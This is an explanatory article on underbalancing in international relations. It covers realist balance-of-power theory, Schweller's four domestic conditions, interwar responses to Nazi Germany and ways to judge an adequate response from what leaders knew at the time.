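# Underbalancing: How Domestic Politics Keeps States from Answering Rising Threats

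## Why states are expected to balance against threats

In international relations, underbalancing is a threatened state's failure to arm or find allies in time, although the danger is real and other states will not remove it on their own. The political scientist Randall Schweller developed the idea in a 2004 article and a 2006 book. Scholars most often return to the case of Britain and France, which responded slowly to Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Judging that a state did too little requires a standard for what it should have done. That standard comes from realism, a family of theories that explain relations between states chiefly by the distribution of power among them.

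### From anarchy to the balance of power

The best-known modern version of the argument is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, by which he means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. A government that fears a violent neighbour has no police to call. He then assumes that states want at least to survive as states. Survival is far from assured. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy*, a primer from a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, cites Poland, Estonia and Latvia, which had disappeared into the German and Russian empires before the First World War. Governments also cannot be certain what others intend, now or in ten years, so none can safely rely on goodwill alone.

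If all this holds, each state has reason to watch how strong the others are becoming. A state that far outgrows its neighbours could coerce or conquer them, whatever its present leaders promise, so the neighbours build up their arms or join forces. Waltz expects weaker states, if free to choose, to "flock to the weaker side", because the stronger side threatens them and the weaker side values their help more. He expects this only if the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack.

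A balance of power can form even if no state intends it. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, describe two processes in Waltz's account: selection, in which competition rewards some conduct and punishes other conduct, and socialisation, in which leaders come to regard the rewarded conduct as prudent. A government that ignores a rising rival should therefore suffer for it, and other governments should take note.

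### Power and threat

Power alone is a poor guide to who allies against whom. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the states of Western Europe allied with the Americans against the Soviets. Stephen Walt, one of Waltz's students, proposed an amendment to explain such cases. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) argued that states balance against threats, and that a state's power is only one part of the threat it poses. The other parts are its proximity, its offensive capability (how well its forces can attack as opposed to defend) and how aggressive its intentions appear. Of two equally strong states, the one that seems more aggressive should provoke more resistance.

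The coalitions against Germany are the standard illustration. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, cites figures showing that before the First World War Britain, France and Russia together held 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet military spending exceeded Germany's by roughly 4.5 to 1. States that cared only about power would have had no reason to build such a surplus, and Walt argues that Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its resources would suggest. The Second World War figure is weaker evidence because the Soviet Union and the United States entered that war only after Germany and Japan had attacked them, so the size of the final coalition reflects Hitler's choices as well as those of his opponents.

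Walt's main test in 1988 concerned four states of Southwest Asia (Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan) during the Cold War. In 1946, with Soviet troops slow to leave Iran, its prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation, and in August he took three members of the communist Tudeh party into the cabinet. By late September he had concluded that conciliation was not working. He dismissed the Tudeh ministers in October, days before Washington announced that it would sell Iran arms. Several histories credit the dismissal largely to the American ambassador's private urging. Walt stresses how little the Americans had promised, and reads the episode as a weak state resisting a powerful neighbour without any guarantee of help.

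Under this amendment, perceived intentions count, so a state may balance late simply because its leaders have misread the other side. Walt writes in a note that the slow response to Nazi Germany in the 1930s ended when events removed any confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims. This reading explains the delay without domestic politics, but it requires evidence that the leaders who delayed were confused about those aims and acted once they understood them.

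### What a threatened state can do

Balancing means building arms or alliances to stop a stronger or threatening state from dominating. In internal balancing, a state relies on its own arms and resources, as the United States did when President Truman began to mobilise the country against the Soviet Union in 1947. In external balancing, it relies on allies, as France and Russia did when they allied against Germany in the 1890s. Arms require money and labour that a government must get from its own society, while an ally may draw a state into a war or fail to fight when needed.

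Instead of balancing, a state may bandwagon, pass the buck or appease. A state that bandwagons aligns itself with the stronger or more threatening side, for safety or for a share of the gains. Italy did this in June 1940, when it joined Germany's war as France was already collapsing. Buck-passing means leaving another threatened state to stop the aggressor. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Appeasement means making concessions to a potential aggressor in the hope of satisfying it. The usual example is the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France accepted Germany's annexation of the Czechoslovak borderlands.

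These labels describe a government's aims, and one act can fit more than one of them. Christensen and Snyder see the Soviet Union's August 1939 pact with Germany as passing the buck to France and Britain, while Schweller sees it as bandwagoning with Hitler. All three agree that Stalin expected Germany and the Western powers to wear each other out. He could hope both to stay out of that war and to take territory during it, and the pact served both aims.

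### Why passing the buck can make sense

Suppose three states fear a fourth. If any one of them stops it, all three are safe, so each has an interest in letting the others act first. Christensen and Snyder identify two motives. A state may want to avoid burdens that turn out to be unnecessary, or it may expect to end up relatively stronger by standing aside while its rivals and the aggressor weaken each other. A state can act on either motive without being foolish or timid. But if all three reason this way, no coalition forms in time and the aggressor can defeat them one by one. Hitler did much of this before 1940, and seizing Czechoslovakia alone gave him access to the equipment and industry that had sustained thirty-four divisions. The problem arises under multipolarity, a world of three or more great powers. Waltz points out that when there are only two, no third state is strong enough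 for either to pass the buck to.

Multipolarity cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Waltz also associates it with the opposite error. In 1914 the continental powers tied themselves so closely to their allies that they went to war together, a pattern that Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. Europe was multipolar before both world wars, and Germany was the rising danger each time. Christensen and Snyder also argue that Austria-Hungary mattered no more to the military balance in 1914 than Czechoslovakia did in 1938. Waltz's theory allows for either behaviour, so it does not explain why one occurred rather than the other.

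Their answer is leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. If attackers can win quickly, an ally left alone may be defeated within weeks, so a state has to fight beside it from the first day. If defenders have the advantage, the ally can probably hold out unaided, and even a victorious aggressor will be too exhausted to pose much of a threat to states that stayed out. Most soldiers and statesmen wrongly expected short, decisive wars before 1914, and after four years of trench warfare they wrongly expected long, indecisive ones.

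The comparison between the two crises is strong largely because Russia's position was so similar in both. At the end of 1913 and again at the end of 1939, Germany and Russia were likely to fight eventually, Germany would almost certainly attack in the West first, and Russia stood to gain militarily from two or three years' delay. Yet in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, because it feared that France would fall without help, and the Germans destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Stalin instead waited, having declared in March 1939 that the democracies were stronger than Germany economically and militarily. One of his generals, back from the Spanish Civil War, had also persuaded him that massed tanks could not achieve a breakthrough. According to Nikita Khrushchev, when France collapsed in 1940 Stalin asked the Politburo, "Couldn't they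 put up any resistance at all?"

Britain's position in 1914 was the opposite, and its behavior also fits the argument. Because the Channel and its fleet protected it, Britain could send an initial force of about four divisions and leave most of the early fighting to France and Russia. It abandoned this policy only in 1916, when both allies seemed close to exhaustion.

Christensen and Snyder offer two possible sources for these beliefs about offence and defence and do not choose between them. People may generalise from the last big war. Alternatively, the beliefs may reflect who controls policy: generals, left to themselves, prefer offensive plans, whereas the civilians in charge in the 1930s may have embraced the defensive because it gave them a strategic excuse for passing the buck. If leaders had honestly learned the wrong lesson from the trenches, buck-passing was a reasonable response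 to a mistaken estimate. If they adopted the estimate because they already wanted to avoid the burden of fighting, the belief in defence explains rather little, and their strong desire to avoid that burden still needs explaining.

### Domestic politics and the transmission belt

A single state's failure to balance does not refute Waltz. He wrote that a theory of international politics can identify the pressures on states but not "just how, and how effectively, the units of a system will respond". His claim concerns the pattern over time, and a coalition did eventually form and destroy Nazi Germany. Such failures are still awkward for the theory. If competition makes states prudent, capable governments with much to lose should be the least likely to neglect a nearby threat. And if the distribution of power sets the pressures, states in similar positions should respond in similar ways, but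 they often do not.

Many scholars explain foreign policy by a state's ideology, parties or economic structure. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, objects that states with similar domestic systems often behave differently abroad, while dissimilar states in similar situations often behave alike. Reviewing a group of then-recent books, Rose gave the name neoclassical realism to a position between purely domestic explanations and Waltz's focus on the international system. It treats relative international power as the independent variable, which sets the pressures on a state, and domestic factors as intervening variables, which shape the state's foreign policy in response.

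Aaron Friedberg, a historian of British decline, observed that most structural realists treat rational calculation as a reliable, invisible transmission belt that carries changes in material power straight into policy. Rose argues that no "immediate or perfect transmission belt" exists, and the books he reviews suggest two points where the link between power and policy is imperfect.

The first is perception, because policy follows what officials believe about power, and they may notice a change late or measure it badly. Friedberg found that British officials around 1900 argued over their country's relative strength using simple numerical indicators, which often prevailed because they were familiar, not because they measured the right thing. As a result, Britain responded to its decline haltingly and inconsistently.

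The second is extraction, a state's taking of money, labour and goods from its society. A rich country is not necessarily a strong state. Fareed Zakaria describes how the United States after the Civil War, then perhaps the richest country in the world, passed up most of its chances to expand because its presidents had only a tiny central bureaucracy, which could not get men or money from the state governments or the public. Truman in 1947 and Mao Zedong in 1958 both saw a danger clearly and wanted costly long-term mobilisation to meet it. Thomas Christensen argues that each used conflict with the other's country to win public support for that mobilisation.

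Rose faults rival realists for invoking domestic causes ad hoc whenever power fails to explain a case, but neoclassical realists are open to the same criticism. With enough domestic factors to choose from, a scholar can explain any policy after the fact. Scholars can guard against this by specifying beforehand which conditions obstruct balancing and how, and then comparing states, or the same state at different times, facing similar dangers.

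### German moves, 1933 to 1939

Interwar Europe supplies the most frequent tests, and the events to which governments had to respond are these:

- 30 January 1933: Adolf Hitler becomes chancellor.
- 14 October 1933: Germany walks out of the World Disarmament Conference and announces that it will leave the League of Nations.
- March 1935: Germany reveals that it has an air force and reintroduces conscription, both in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement of 1919.
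- 7 March 1936: German troops enter the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium that the treaty had demilitarised.
- 12–13 March 1938: Germany occupies and annexes Austria.
- 1 October 1938: after the Munich agreement, German troops begin to occupy the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia.
- 15 March 1939: Germany occupies Prague and the rest of the Czech lands.
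- 23 August 1939: Germany and the Soviet Union sign a non-aggression pact, with a secret protocol dividing Eastern Europe between them.
- 1 September 1939: Germany invades Poland. Britain and France declare war two days later.

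## What counts as underbalancing

Britain and France answered most of Hitler's moves with protests, concessions and gradual rearmament. Whether this was underbalancing depends on how the term is defined. Schweller (2004) introduced the idea in *Unanswered Threats* to describe states that fail to recognise dangerous threats, choose not to react to them, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". Schweller thinks the feeble response is the most common of these failures. It is also the hardest to identify, because an observer has to know how strong a response would have been enough.

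On that wording alone, almost any state that was ever overrun would qualify. Luxembourg had a few hundred soldiers and gendarmes when Germany invaded in May 1940, and a few thousand would have made no difference. Schweller's 2006 book, *Unanswered Threats*, gives a fuller and narrower definition. As quoted in Stangler's (2012) review, a state underbalances when it fails to balance, or balances inefficiently, against "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", and its own efforts are "essential to deter or defeat it". A case must meet all four of these conditions to count as underbalancing.

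### The four conditions

Inaction counts as underbalancing only if the aggressor is dangerous, so a government that does nothing about a strong but harmless neighbour has made no mistake. Schweller also makes an exception for a world in which one state is overwhelmingly strong. According to Herrington (2012), in another review of the book, Schweller holds that the other great powers do not balance against such a state because they are too weak and because they see their own well-being as tied to it. Herrington objects that the balance of power is usually thought to exist to prevent any state from becoming that strong, and suggests that earlier underbalancing may help explain how one does. If so, governments may be right not to resist a dominant state now, even though their predecessors should have.

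The aggressor must also be impossible to appease. Schweller separates rising powers with limited aims, such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, from revolutionary ones, such as Mao's China. A government can sometimes satisfy a state with limited aims, and a concession that ends the danger is less burdensome than an arms race. Stangler reports Schweller's warning that a revolutionary state will keep making gains if others underestimate it, while a state with limited aims may become revolutionary, and so impossible to appease, if others treat it as if it already were.

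Appeasement can fail even when a rising state's ambitions are limited. In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), which combines game theory with cases from the 1930s and present-day Southeast Asia, Savic and Shirkey reason that balancing is a burden on both sides, so a rising state and its neighbours would prefer a settlement if they could reach one and rely on each other to keep it. But the rising state cannot bind itself never to use its gains against those who conceded them, because its leaders may change their minds or more aggressive leaders may replace them. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, and Savic and Shirkey argue that all balancing results from one. On their account, a state can be unappeasable even if it sincerely wants nothing more at present. Inspection sometimes helps. They point out that Ronald Reagan never trusted Soviet intentions but still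 signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because it let each side check what the other was doing.

The state's own effort must be essential to stopping the aggressor. This excludes a state too weak to affect the result and a state whose allies will stop the aggressor without it. But if either of two countries could stop an aggressor alone and neither does, each could argue that its own effort was not essential because the other's would have been enough. Neither would then count as underbalancing, even though the aggressor wins. "Essential" therefore has to mean necessary given what the other states are likely to do.

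Finally, the response must be absent or inefficient. A state that arms as far as its resources allow, finds what allies it can and is still conquered has not underbalanced. A state can also underbalance and eventually win. Schweller counts Brazil and Argentina as having underbalanced against Paraguay, which went to war with them in the 1860s and lost only after years of fighting. Savic and Shirkey define balancing as marshalling military resources against a threat that has yet to materialise, so fighting back after an invasion does not count. By this standard, Soviet and American mobilisation after the attacks of 1941 does not make up for any earlier failure to prepare.

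### Similar strategies

A state makes the opposite error, overbalancing, when it arms or allies against a country that poses no threat, or does far more than a real threat requires. Because each term describes the response to a particular opponent, a state can overbalance against one country while underbalancing against another.

A state may also choose not to balance. Stangler calls this "nonbalancing" and includes buck-passing, diplomacy and keeping one's distance. Savic and Shirkey study a form they call hiding, in which a government recognises a threat and makes a calculated choice to do nothing about it. The government may hope that the threat will pass, fear provoking it, or think that resisting the aggressor and joining it are both too risky. Nonbalancing becomes underbalancing only if the aggressor is dangerous and unappeasable and the state's own effort is essential. A carefully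 considered policy can still count as underbalancing, because Schweller expressly includes states that choose not to react.

Buck-passing, appeasement and bandwagoning are policies, whereas underbalancing is a judgment that a state's overall response was inadequate to the danger. Schweller found a mix of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement in French policy before the Second World War, as Herrington notes, and still judged the whole an underreaction. Buck-passing counts as underbalancing only when the state expected to do the fighting cannot or will not do enough.

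Bandwagoning is harder to classify. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, drew attention to states that bandwagon for spoils. It seems odd to fault such a state for not resisting a partner it wants to succeed, but the state may have misjudged that partner. The Soviet Union took eastern Poland under its 1939 pact with Germany, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. The Soviet army grew quickly in the meantime, so the pact did bring some benefit. But Stalin dismissed warnings of the attack, and Schweller uses him as an example of leaders who want so badly to avoid war that they interpret the evidence as showing war is less likely.

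A policy is both appeasement and underbalancing when a government makes concessions to an aggressor that no concession will satisfy, and does so instead of acquiring the arms and allies it needs. It is only appeasement if the aggressor can be satisfied, or if the concessions buy time for adequate rearmament. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that Britain was buying time. On their reading, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and believed that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936. They made concessions to delay a war they expected until rearmament had reversed the balance, around the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) debate this interpretation in *Correspondence*. Even if it is correct, it explains only what the government intended. The rearmament could still have been too slow, or the concessions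 could have strengthened Germany more than the delay strengthened Britain.

### Four invented cases

Real cases come with disputed facts, so it helps to try the definition on simple ones first.

**A small state that cannot affect the outcome.** A country with 10,000 soldiers borders an aggressor with a million, and no ally can reach it. It could double its army by closing schools and hospitals, but 20,000 soldiers would neither deter nor stop an invasion. It keeps its army small and tries not to provoke the aggressor. This is not underbalancing, because the country's effort is not essential. The answer would change if the country controlled the only mountain pass into the aggressor's next target. The case is less clear if the country is one of ten such states that could hold a defensive line together. If the other nine do nothing, the tenth cannot change the result, so its effort is not essential,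 and the same is true of each of the others. Under the definition, none of the ten has underbalanced, although they have failed as a group. For small states that could combine, it makes more sense to ask whether the group underbalanced.

Suppose a government spends almost nothing on defence and leaves the fighting to its ally, which defeats the aggressor within a month. Under a literal reading of the definition, the government did not underbalance, because its effort turned out to be unnecessary. But if its own general staff had put the ally's chances at one in three and advised that joint preparations would make victory likely, the government gambled recklessly and was lucky. To count this as underbalancing, we have to judge whether the effort appeared essential when the government made its choice.

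When a state delays in order to arm, whether the delay counts as underbalancing depends on how fast each side is arming and what the state gives up for the time. Suppose the state has 100 units of military strength and the aggressor has 120, and each year the state can add 30 while the aggressor adds 10. They are level after one year, and the state leads by 160 to 140 after two, so it has good reason to wait. But if the aggressor will wait only in exchange for a border province whose factories and fortifications are worth 30 units, then after two years the aggressor has 170 and the state is still behind, at 160. A government that could arm at this rate but does not cannot justify its delay as time to arm.

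Leaders can seldom know these numbers. Savic and Shirkey mention uncertainty about the speed of rearmament, economic growth, shifting alliances and new technology. They also point out that a government that waits this year has to decide again next year. In their model, states are more tempted to put off dealing with a threat than to pass it to another state. Savic and Shirkey find the same in the 1930s, when Britain and France hoped to be better placed against Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. A series of postponements can add up to underbalancing even if each one looked sensible at the time.

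A state can arm heavily and still underbalance if it arms against the wrong threat. For example, a country might spend a quarter of its income on a fleet to fight a naval power that has no hostile intentions toward it, while a neighbour masses tanks on its land border, which only two weak divisions defend. The country is overbalancing against the naval power and underbalancing against the neighbour. Scholars can use total military spending to compare balancing across many states, but by that measure this country would look very well prepared. Underbalancing depends on how much of the country's effort would count against the particular aggressor.

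### The hindsight problem

The case of the lucky government shows that judging a policy by its result can excuse a bad decision. More often critics worry about the reverse, that a bad result makes a reasonable decision look foolish. The argument runs as follows:

1. To say that a state underbalanced, a scholar must judge that the aggressor was dangerous and unappeasable, and that the state did too little.
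2. Scholars usually base these judgements on later events: the aggressor kept expanding, war came, or the state lost.
3. Leaders had to decide before those events, on evidence that often fitted both an aggressor with limited aims and one without limits.
4. A reasonable decision on such evidence can still end badly.
5. Later events therefore do not show that the leaders did less than they should have done.

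Savic and Shirkey note that benign and aggressive challengers both have reason to say they mean no harm, so their neighbours learn very little from such declarations. Schweller concedes that "it is often a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior". The reliance on later events also affects which cases scholars study, because a government that did little about a hostile neighbour and was never attacked leaves no famous disaster to explain. The best-known case, appeasement in the 1930s, did end in disaster. Jeffrey Record writes in a monograph on the subject that no historical event has had more influence on American decisions to use force since the Second World War.

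This is a serious problem for a theory that explains underbalancing by domestic politics. If the evidence available in 1936 pointed the wrong way, even a united government with a loyal public might have done too little, and a scholar who blames party quarrels would be giving a political explanation for an honest mistake. Stangler thinks that Schweller never quite overcomes this objection, and finds an inconsistency in the book. Schweller writes that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from 1937 to 1940, judged Hitler less accurately than Winston Churchill did, but not because of misperception, irrationality or naivety. A paragraph later, he accuses Chamberlain of "hubris" for believing that he knew Hitler's intentions. The first statement treats Chamberlain as reasonable but wrong, whereas the second criticizes how he reached his decision, because it implies that he was surer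 than his evidence allowed.

### A benchmark built from what leaders knew

The objection loses most of its force if scholars define an adequate response using only what a government knew, or could readily have found out, when it decided. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) similarly call a foreign policy decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and emerges from a deliberative process, even if it fails. They conclude that most states are rational most of the time. Chamberlain's policy before Munich is one of their few exceptions, according to a University of Navarra review, *Los estados son (casi) siempre racionales en política internacional*. Scholars can thus fault a policy of the 1930s without appealing to how it turned out.

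The benchmark for underbalancing has to include an estimate of how much was needed, as well as a test of reasoning. A cabinet might reason soundly about the danger, agree that it needs fifty divisions, and still approve only ten because it fears losing the next election.

Uncertainty about intentions does not make such an estimate impossible. Let *p* be the chance, on the evidence of the time, that the other state is dangerous and unappeasable. Let *L* be the loss that arming would prevent if it is, *c* the cost of arming, and *k* the harm done if arming provokes a state that would otherwise have been satisfied. Arming is worthwhile when

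*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*.

If *p* is one in four, *L* is 100, and *c* and *k* are both 10, the left side is 25 and the right side is 17.5, so the government should arm even though it thinks the other state can probably be satisfied. If *k* is 30, the right side rises to 32.5 and the government should hold back. Nobody can measure these quantities so precisely. The example shows only that a leader who defends inaction by saying "we could not be sure of his intentions" also has to explain why the possible loss was small or the danger of provocation large.

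Savic and Shirkey argue that uncertainty about an opponent's capabilities is a greater obstacle than uncertainty about its intentions. To work out what forces it would need, a government must know how strong the opponent is, but it need not be sure that the opponent is hostile. They find that Britain and France were largely convinced of Hitler's revisionist goals but much less sure how far German rearmament had gone. This weakens the excuse that nobody could have known what Hitler wanted, but doesn't refute it. A British minister could be sure that Hitler meant to overturn the Versailles settlement and still think he would stop after that. The benchmark therefore has to establish whether ministers thought Germany could not be appeased, which is a stronger belief than thinking it revisionist.

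Much of the evidence for such a benchmark lies in government archives. Intelligence reports show what officials believed about the aggressor's forces and plans, if historians know when each report reached decision-makers. Diplomatic papers show what help officials could expect from allies. Military staffs' advice is especially useful if they wrote it before ministers told them their budget, because the gap between that advice and the approved programme is a rough measure of the shortfall. But staffs have their own interests and may inflate their requirements or trim them to what they expect to get, so historians need several independent estimates. They should also avoid relying on whichever critic later proved right, since warnings like Churchill's are famous partly because war came.

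Researchers need economic records to show what the state could have afforded, and they should separate material limits from political ones. A country cannot build aircraft without aluminium or skilled workers, and the benchmark should allow for that. But if the benchmark also treats the spending parliament was willing to approve as a fixed limit, hardly any state will count as having underbalanced, because the definition of what was possible will already include the domestic obstacles that Schweller wants to study.

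Scholars also have to apply the benchmark separately at each date. The German occupation of Prague in March 1939 was strong evidence that Hitler's aims went beyond uniting German-speakers, but scholars cannot use it to fault a decision made during the Rhineland crisis three years earlier. If a government claims it was buying time, they have to check at each date whether factories, orders and recruitment were on course for the year it expected to be ready.

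Competent advisers would have disagreed about the right response at most of these dates, so the benchmark can only be a range of adequate responses. A state underbalances when its response falls clearly below that range. Some states will have underbalanced without ever being attacked. A fair test of what causes underbalancing has to include them alongside the famous failures, but finding them takes the same archival work, and researchers have no war to help them identify the cases.

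## Four domestic conditions and how they combine

Schweller looks to four domestic conditions to explain why a state's response falls below the adequate range: elite consensus, elite cohesion, government vulnerability and social cohesion. In a passage that Stangler quotes, Schweller writes that the first two mainly affect a state's willingness to balance, while the other two affect its ability to extract the resources. The division is rough, since a state's ability can also affect its willingness. Ministers who expect a tax revolt, for example, may persuade themselves that rearmament is unnecessary.

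### The four variables

Schweller treats elite consensus as the degree to which policymakers agree on whether a threat exists, how serious it is and what to do about it. Ministers can agree about the danger but disagree about the response. Consensus can also lead to inaction, because if every minister thinks a hostile neighbour is harmless, the state does nothing.

Elite cohesion is the degree to which a government's leadership is free of lasting internal factions. Schweller describes a leadership with low cohesion as "fragmented by persistent internal divisions", and this persistence separates cohesion from the previous variable, consensus. Two ministers who quarrel over one treaty lack consensus. If they belong to camps that have opposed each other over schools, land and the succession for fifteen years, they also lack cohesion. Sok (2024), in *The Philippines’ Changing Foreign Policy Strategy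 toward China and the United States*, a Leiden master's thesis that applies all four variables to one country, quotes Schweller's list of what such camps may form around, which includes ideology, religion, bureaucratic interest, region, economic sector and class.

Government vulnerability is the risk that voters, parliament or force will remove those in power. Schweller calls it "regime or government vulnerability", a term that covers both a cabinet about to lose a confidence vote and a monarchy facing revolution. The challengers may be opposition parties, interest groups or the state's own army.

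Social cohesion is the degree to which a society's groups accept one another and the state's institutions. Groups in a cohesive society can still dislike the current government or disagree about foreign policy.

Elite cohesion does not always come with elite consensus that a threat exists. A cabinet of old friends who had governed together for ten years would be highly cohesive, but it would not balance if they all believed that a neighbour's new divisions posed no threat. Leaders from rival camps can also agree about a danger. The coalition that Churchill formed in May 1940 brought together Conservative and Labour ministers who had opposed each other for two decades, and after some argument they agreed to go on fighting Germany.

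Social cohesion and the government's vulnerability can also vary independently. A minority government may be about to fall even though nobody questions the constitution or dodges military service. Josip Broz Tito, by contrast, firmly controlled Yugoslavia only a few years after many of its Serbs and Croats had been killing one another. When Stalin broke with him in 1948, Yugoslavia armed heavily, and from 1951 it took American military aid. A secure government can apparently make up for much social division, at least if it is willing to use the police.

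### From disagreement to a weak response

Balancing requires taxes, conscripts or a promise to fight for another state, and leaders seldom accept such burdens unless they broadly agree that the threat makes them necessary. If they disagree about whether the threat exists, they usually delay. Disagreement about how to respond can also prevent any response, even when most ministers would prefer some action to none.

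Suppose three ministers must choose by majority vote between an alliance, a larger army and conciliation. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the army, then conciliation, then the alliance. The third prefers conciliation, then the alliance, then the army. The alliance defeats the army, the army defeats conciliation, and conciliation defeats the alliance, each by two votes to one. Whichever policy the cabinet adopts, two ministers will prefer the same alternative and have the votes to reopen the question. The cabinet may well adopt a little of each policy and carry out none of them properly.

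Stangler mentions Schweller's point that democracies may balance more slowly because they have several "veto players", actors who can each stop a policy by refusing consent. If a rearmament programme needs the consent of five such actors, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, it passes only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real veto players influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher, but each additional veto player still gives opponents another chance to block the programme.

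How fast the threat grows also affects agreement. Schweller expects sudden shifts in power to produce more dramatic reactions than gradual ones. When a rival grows by a few percent a year, no single month's evidence is enough to persuade the doubters.

Lasting factions make agreement harder because they judge a defence proposal partly by who will gain from it at home. A larger army means more commands, contracts and prestige for whoever controls the war ministry, and the other factions may resist it for that reason alone. Stangler lists five problems that Schweller associates with low elite cohesion: leaders struggle for power at home, use foreign policy opportunistically to win office, rank external threats differently, disagree about which states to align with, and dispute how much to spend on the periphery. The first two can delay a defence programme even when all the leaders agree that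 the threat is real.

Syailendra's 2017 study of Indonesia, which Sok discusses, found this kind of obstruction. Syailendra argued that factions within the elite and the opposing interests of different parts of the bureaucracy kept Indonesia from developing a stronger response to China's maritime pressure. A ministry that wants Chinese investment and a navy that patrols disputed waters can sincerely disagree about how serious an incident at sea is because their interests differ.

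### From a weak government or a divided society to a weak response

A vulnerable government has to tax voters now to pay for arms, but they are unlikely to thank it for preventing an attack that might never have come. A prime minister with a safe majority and four years left in office can accept the unpopularity, but one who may fall in six months has a strong reason to delay the tax. A successor who is just as insecure will have the same reason.

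Rulers may also fear the forces they would have to raise. A conscript army arms people who may sympathise with the opposition, and a larger officer corps has to recruit from new social groups. The German general staff wanted three new army corps in the expansion of 1913. The Prussian war minister, Josias von Heeringen, objected partly because the army would have to find the extra officers in social circles he considered unsuitable. Germany expanded its army that year, but without the three corps. Although Germany's leaders thought it faced encirclement by France and Russia, some of them ranked the social character of the army above its size.

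Sok also infers from Schweller's theory that a government should turn to allies if it needs its troops against domestic opponents and cannot raise more. Vulnerability would then weaken internal balancing and encourage external balancing. This is plausible for a small state whose ally will protect it in return for a base. It is less plausible if the potential ally wants a partner that will still honour the agreement in two years, because a government that may not last has trouble promising that. Anyone who applies the theory therefore has to say which kind of balancing vulnerability should reduce. Otherwise, a vulnerable government that finds an ally and one that fails to find an ally will both seem to confirm the theory.

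A state with low social cohesion gets less money and fewer soldiers for the same effort, because people who do not regard the state as theirs evade taxes and conscription. Some may even see the foreign power as a protector. Governments often hope that danger will unite such a society. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that outside conflict tends to increase a group's unity, but only if its members already think the group is worth preserving. If they don't, the same danger can split them.

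Belgium in the 1930s shows how a social division can force a government to choose between arms and allies. Belgium had signed a military accord with France in 1920, and many Dutch-speaking Flemings saw it as a sign that French-speakers ran the country. Flemish deputies would not vote for longer military service while the accord was in force. The government renounced it on 6 March 1936, a day before German troops entered the Rhineland, and parliament passed the longer service that December. Belgium got a stronger army but gave up its arrangement for fighting alongside the French, so it is debatable whether it was better prepared.

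A government can also try to manufacture cohesion. In his last chapter, Schweller presents the fascist state as the best example of a state built to mobilise its people, and quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann on the power of inciting them to hatred. Stangler doubts that a national will produced this way is a good sign of successful balancing. This doubt is reasonable because the fascist states used their cohesion to start wars they lost.

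### What each condition would look like in the records

A researcher who wants to use the four variables needs evidence for each, and also has to rule out things that resemble it.

| Condition | Evidence that it is obstructing a response | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low elite consensus | In cabinet minutes, ministers dispute the danger or the remedy; ministries submit rival estimates of the threat; the budget divides money among incompatible plans | Arguments over the details of a programme that every side thinks large enough |
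| Low elite cohesion | The same blocs oppose each other in votes on unrelated matters; ministers resign in groups; factions conduct their own talks with foreign governments | A single dispute that ends when the issue does |
| High government vulnerability | Majorities are small and cabinets short-lived; ministers postpone defence bills until after an election; the best troops stay near the capital | Loud opposition to a government that cannot lose a vote |
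| Low social cohesion | Draft evasion is concentrated in one region or class; arms workers strike for political ends; in polls, groups reject one another or the constitution | Strikes over pay; polls about how dangerous a foreign state is |

Cabinet papers are the most valuable of these sources because they can link a condition to a decision. A majority of four gives a government reason to be afraid, but a memorandum in which the finance minister advises against conscription because the government would lose that majority shows that the fear changed the policy. Ministers are less frank in public, where they are likely to present the same decision as prudence or love of peace. Polls add little for most of the classic cases, since modern opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s. For earlier periods, historians have to infer social cohesion from what people did when the state asked something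 of them.

### How the conditions combine

Princeton University Press counts five causal schemes in Schweller's book, each tracing a route to underbalancing. Sok takes a general model from it:

X → A + B + C → D → Y.

X is the rise of an external threat. A, B and C are the levels of social cohesion, elite cohesion and government vulnerability, which together shape D, elite consensus on a strategy. Y is the strategy the state adopts. Schweller allows for some of the intervening variables to be absent, so a state can underbalance without having every weakness at once.

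According to Stangler, the third of the five schemes combines social fragmentation with government vulnerability in a state that may disintegrate. Schweller applies it to Brazil and Argentina before and during their war with Paraguay in the 1860s. A government that fears losing its provinces cannot safely draw soldiers from them. In 1865 thousands of cavalrymen from Entre Ríos, an Argentine province that had long been at odds with Buenos Aires, deserted rather than march against Paraguay. Stangler nevertheless finds the scheme an imperfect fit for the war and considers this the weakest chapter of the book. The case does suggest that an estimate of a state's cohesion can become badly wrong within a few years, since Schweller argues that Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, mistook Argentina for the divided state it had been from 1852 to 1861.

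Other routes to underbalancing follow from the definitions of the variables, whether or not they match Schweller's remaining schemes. The simplest involves only a mistaken consensus. One of Schweller's illustrations is the German invasion of the Soviet Union. Stalin had no voters to fear and had killed or exiled his rivals, but he dismissed warnings of the invasion. Factions may also be enough by themselves. In a secure and peaceful state whose leaders belong to two permanent camps, each loyal to a different foreign patron, one camp may repudiate every treaty the other signs.

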